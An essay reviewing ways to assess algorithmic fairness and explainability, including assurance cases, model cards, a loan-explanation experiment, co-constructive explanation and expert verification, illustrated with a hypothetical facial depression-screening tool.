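Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fair by design* that Northpointe has still not made public its reasons for preferring one measure of fairness. They want developers to put such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. Engineers already write assurance cases to show regulators that a nuclear plant or an aircraft component is safe. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) proposed extending the method to ethical claims.

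The writer starts with a general claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Part of a case for a medical tool might look like this:

- The tool is fair.
  - It does not discriminate against patients. Evidence: error rates by age, sex and ethnicity.
  - Clinicians can understand its predictions. Evidence: results of tests with clinicians.
  - It does not burden clinicians unfairly. Evidence: a written agreement on who monitors it and who is liable for its errors.

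Kaas and colleagues apply the method to a tool that predicts which patients with Type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers began with 476,000 patient records from Bradford, England, selected 42,000, and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. They trained four models and combined their predictions. They also calculated how much each input contributed, to make the tool easier to explain.

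Several of these choices needed better justification. The developers filled in missing measurements with the average from other patients. Suppose the average body mass index is 29 overall but 34 in a group whose members often miss check-ups. Filling their gaps with 29 would make them look healthier than they are, and a list of important inputs would not reveal this. The developers chose the four model types because other diabetes researchers commonly used them.

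They measured success with the default statistics in their software: accuracy, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for lucky guesses:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

If the tool is right for 85% of patients and chance alone would give 70%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. Neither figure shows which patients get the wrong predictions. The tool could be right for 88% of 900 patients in one group and 58% of 100 patients in another, and its overall accuracy would still be 85%.

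Other questions in the case concern clinicians, whom studies of fairness often overlook. Should a doctor treat the prediction like a second opinion from a junior colleague or a senior one? What happens to a doctor who overrides it and is wrong? If nobody decides this in advance, the doctor may become a "liability sink" and take the blame when the whole system fails.

The importance scores support only the claim about understanding. Kaas and colleagues add that the choice of explanation method also needs justification, because some methods can mask unfair predictions. They offer the case as an illustration, so it shows how their approach exposes gaps in an argument but not that developers would fill them.

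### Model cards and the ABOUT ML guidance

Much of the evidence for an assurance case can come from ordinary documentation. Datasheets document datasets, and model cards describe how a model works, what it is for and how well it performs, ideally for each group separately. A model card for COMPAS could have revealed much of what ProPublica had to investigate.

Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* recommends starting such documents before anyone writes code, because developers who wait may no longer know why they made a choice. It advises teams to hold a "premortem", a meeting to imagine how the system could fail. It also advises them to pick their evaluation criteria before they pick a type of model, because they may otherwise be tempted to choose criteria on which their favourite model does well. Teams should also record who will monitor the system after release.

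Partnership on AI accepts that transparency alone does not ensure good outcomes and can do harm, for example if a hospital publishes patients' scans to be open about its training data. Burr and Leslie are harsher, calling model cards and datasheets "nowhere near enough" without a change in how organisations work. But a model card that gives error rates by group lets an outsider challenge a claim that a developer would otherwise only assert.

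### Choosing an explanation by testing it on users

A developer choosing among several explanation methods could show each to users and keep the one that does best. Few of the papers that Johnson and colleagues reviewed had tested explanations on anyone, so this could be progress, depending on what the developer counts as doing best.

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) describes an experiment in which 800 people were asked to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. The algorithm used the applicant's sex in only half of the scenarios. In those, the case came from real data on a woman the algorithm would have accepted if she had been a man. Each of the eight groups of 100 people saw either a points-based scorecard, a chart of Shapley values, two counterfactual statements or no explanation. The table shows how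 many participants criticised the decision in a free-text comment.

| Explanation | Sexist decision | Decision that ignored sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | (not reported) |
| Scorecard | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactual statements | 38% | 39% |

John-Mathews calls an explanation's ability to expose an unethical decision its denunciatory power. A simple way to measure it is

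P(criticism | unfair decision) − P(criticism | fair decision)

which gives 16 percentage points for the scorecard, 11 for the Shapley chart and −1 for the counterfactuals. On ratings of fairness and trust, the Shapley chart did best.

A bank that wanted fewer complaints would choose counterfactuals, the only method that significantly reduced criticism of the sexist decision compared with no explanation. The counterfactuals reduced criticism because they told applicants only how a different loan amount or a shorter term would have changed the result. The software left out sex because applicants can't change it, so both groups read the same two statements. The bank could choose this method without intending to deceive anyone, just by running a satisfaction survey and acting on the results.

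Nobody in the study observed a bank doing this, so the claim about what companies will choose is inferred from their incentives. The scorecard result is also less reliable than it looks. In the paper's appendix, the sexist version gives applicants a total of 201 points and requires more than 210, but the points it lists for them add up to 243. The 201 seems to come from the version that leaves out applicants' sex. Some participants may have criticised the decision because the sums were wrong.

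The effect of an explanation depends on the reader as well as the method. With results for the scorecard and the Shapley chart combined, 62% of participants with higher education criticised the sexist decision and 46% criticised the other decision. Among participants without higher education, the figures were 40% and 31%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A bank that relied on customers to report discrimination would therefore hear less from those without higher education, who may already find it hardest to complain.

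John-Mathews suggests two approaches. Regulators could set standards for explanations and have auditors check explanations against them without relying on users' reactions, or developers could include an unfair decision in their tests and measure whether many kinds of people notice it. The approaches seem compatible, since an auditor could also run the developers' test.

### Explanations that system and user build together

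A written statement that a smaller loan would have been approved gives the applicant no way to ask whether a man would also have had to request less. In *Explanation as a social practice*, Rohlfing and colleagues (2020) object to treating an explanation as complete once it accurately describes a system's internals, because this takes little account of the person receiving it. They propose that the explainer and the listener build the explanation together.

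Co-constructive explanation involves monitoring, in which the explainer checks what the listener has understood, and scaffolding, in which the explainer adjusts the help to fit. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) applies both ideas to language models. It also separates subjective understanding, which is how well people think they understand, from objective understanding, which is how well they actually do. A fluent conversation could easily increase subjective understanding without improving objective understanding.

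Later experiments with robots are encouraging but narrow. *SHIFT* (2025) summarises work in which people performed a task better when explanations included negations (what not to do) than when they were purely affirmative. In other studies, a robot tutor that hesitated while speaking regained people's attention, and they remembered more. *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (2025) reports that people learned better when a small robot guiding them through touchscreen tasks chose how to phrase its instructions according to their attention and progress.

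A tutor and a pupil both want the pupil to succeed, but a lender may prefer that an applicant not discover a reason to sue. Dialogue would let the applicant ask whether her sex affected the decision, a factor the counterfactual statements did not mention. The lender would still decide which questions the system answers truthfully. An assessor could test for this by asking questions the lender may not want answered and comparing the answers with the model's behaviour.

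### A tool that screens for depression

Suppose a company offers a clinic software that records patients' faces during video appointments and flags those who may be depressed. The software comes with heat maps and a list of the facial movements that counted most. The clinic could organise its assessment like this:

| Stage | Question | Who can answer it | Evidence needed | What an explanation adds |
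|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Would this help patients more than a short questionnaire? | Psychiatrists and patients | A trial comparing patients' health under each method | Nothing |
| Data | Whose faces did the company record, and did they agree to this use? | Statisticians and privacy lawyers | Consent records and counts by group and diagnosis | Little, though it may expose a telltale camera or background |
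| Labels | What did "depressed" mean in the training data? | Clinical psychologists | A comparison with diagnostic interviews | Little |
| Model | What is the software reacting to? | Machine-learning researchers and neurologists | Tests on altered videos and error rates by group | A great deal, if it is faithful |
| Deployment | At what score should the clinic act? | Statisticians and clinic managers | The local rate of depression and the staff available | Nothing |
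| Use | Do doctors notice its mistakes? | Psychologists who study decisions | An experiment that includes known errors | Possibly a lot, but it could also make doctors too trusting |
| Monitoring and recourse | Does it keep working, and can patients challenge it? | Epidemiologists, lawyers and patients | Missed cases, complaints and their results | Something specific for a patient to dispute |

The clinic should start with the first question, because a bad answer to it makes the rest unnecessary. If the company took its labels from a questionnaire, even a perfect model would only predict answers that patients could give in a few minutes. The camera might still help people who can't or won't fill in a form, but the company would have to show that. The weak link between faces and momentary emotions is a reason for caution. The camera might still detect depression, though, since depression lasts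 for weeks and may affect movement in other ways.

Informed consent is difficult to establish even if every patient has signed a consent form. In *Operationalising ethics in artificial intelligence for healthcare*, Solanki, Grundy and Hussain (2022) note that people seldom read or understand the terms of health apps, and that some may not know that an app is collecting data from their voice or screen taps. A patient who agrees to a video appointment has not necessarily agreed to have her face analysed. The monitoring may also distress some patients, such as people with schizophrenia who fear surveillance.

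The explanation becomes most useful at the modelling stage, and mainly because people from different fields look at it. Suppose it shows that the software relies on how little the mouth and cheeks move. An engineer might find this reassuring, since it fits the popular idea of a depressed face. A neurologist would recognise that Parkinson's disease also reduces facial movement. A statistician could then check the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, and might find the following:

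| Patients without depression | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Parkinson's disease | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 860 | 150 | 17% |

The problem does not show in the overall false positive rate of 20%. The explanation gave the neurologist more reason to raise Parkinson's, and without the neurologist, the statistician would probably not have thought to separate these 40 patients.

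If the tool also catches 80 of the 100 depressed patients, it flags 260 people in total and is wrong about 69% of them. A clinic with time for 130 follow-up interviews would have to raise the threshold and miss more cases, hire staff, or leave people waiting after telling them they may be ill.

To test the explanation in use, the clinic could show doctors some of the wrongly flagged Parkinson's patients and count how many the doctors clear, with and without the heat map. Asking whether the doctors liked the heat map would be easier but would not show whether it helps them catch these errors.

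The clinic also has to decide who is responsible. Solanki and colleagues describe the case of a suicide that an algorithm failed to predict, and say it is unresolved whether the algorithm, the developer, the clinician or the manufacturer is at fault. They say it is also unclear what should happen when a clinician disagrees with a high-risk prediction. The clinic can't settle the law, but it can name someone to review such disagreements and give that person the authority to switch the tool off.

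### Cost, box-ticking and blurred responsibility

A small clinic can't hire all the experts in the table. Partnership on AI says that even documentation needs money and support from senior managers, that the first round costs the most, and that a process can become too daunting to maintain. Clinics could share assessments, or regulators could require the company to pay for one. But some facts, such as the rate of depression, have to be established locally. For low-stakes uses, a full assessment would often cost more than the harm it prevented.

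People can also complete every part of an assessment without changing anything. The company selling the tool would probably write the tool's assurance case, and has an interest in choosing claims it can support. Burr and Leslie want developers to reflect throughout a project and involve the people it affects, partly to avoid "ethics washing". That advice is sensible but hard to enforce. A simpler safeguard is to decide before the assessment which results would stop the project, and to let someone outside the company add claims to the case.

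Dividing the work among professions also risks leaving the labels unchecked, because the lawyer may assume that the psychologist has checked them while the psychologist assumes that the statistician has. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it, but also warns that explanations can obscure accountability. For example, a clinic might give doctors a heat map and then blame them for missing the error it supposedly revealed.

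The most serious objection is that little evidence shows interdisciplinary review leads to better systems. The COMPAS example is hypothetical, the diabetes case is an illustration, and the ABOUT ML guidance reports no outcomes. Real cases are mixed. In one clear success, doctors explained the asthma rule that had puzzled the pneumonia researchers. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients and outside advisers, but its model still showed signs of bias in the pilot. The scrutiny may have made the model easier to stop.

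Researchers could test this by planting faults at different stages of several systems, giving the systems to mixed teams and to equally large teams of engineers, and counting the faults each team finds and the false alarms it raises. The test would show whether the extra disciplines are worth paying for, but not whether organisations act on what reviewers tell them.

### Verification instead of explanation

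*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues against reforming post-hoc explanation. It proposes that experts in each field test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, then certify the system. Patients take prescribed drugs without understanding the pharmacology because they trust qualified doctors and pharmacists, and they would rely on certified AI in the same way. Developers would still study models' internals to find bugs, but would not offer their findings to the public as reasons to trust a decision.

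Their argument includes a dilemma about the simpler model that stands in for an opaque one. If the stand-in is complete and faithful, the original was never really opaque and the stand-in is unnecessary. If it is incomplete or unfaithful, someone needs a further model to explain how the two are related, then another to explain that one, and so on without end.

The first half resembles Rudin's argument and has some force, but the second half does not follow. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can check it by walking, so they don't need a second map to explain it. Similarly, the developers who suspected that their classifier relied on words in message headers could check by deleting those words and retraining it.

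Afroogh and colleagues make a stronger argument against the proposal to keep post-hoc explanations and have experts check them. An expert's approval does not make an unfaithful explanation faithful, and may make it more persuasive. They also argue that when several AI agents call tools in an unpredictable order, explanations work badly and complete logs of the agents' actions would be more useful. The incidents with Claude support this, since Anthropic scanned transcripts to look for further cases.

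For some questions about the depression tool, verification would be more useful than a heat map. Psychiatrists could interview a sample of flagged and unflagged patients and measure how often the software was wrong, without needing to know how it worked.

Experts certifying a system would first have to choose what to verify. If they had tested the health algorithm against future costs, they would have certified it, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Northpointe had verified COMPAS on one measure of fairness, and ProPublica objected on the basis of another. Neither check would have shown whether people had consented to the use of their data.

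Verification can also miss faults that an explanation would expose, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia models. If verifiers see the software's output before they judge a case, they may follow its mistakes, as clinicians did in the experiment with biased models.

Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert panels can share the biases of their profession, delay useful systems and serve powerful interests by controlling who may certify. They add that experts may disagree for legitimate reasons when values are at stake. Interdisciplinary assessment has much the same problems, but a panel from one profession is less likely to notice what it has overlooked. For example, a panel of psychiatrists could certify the depression tool as accurate overall without checking its accuracy separately for patients with Parkinson's disease.
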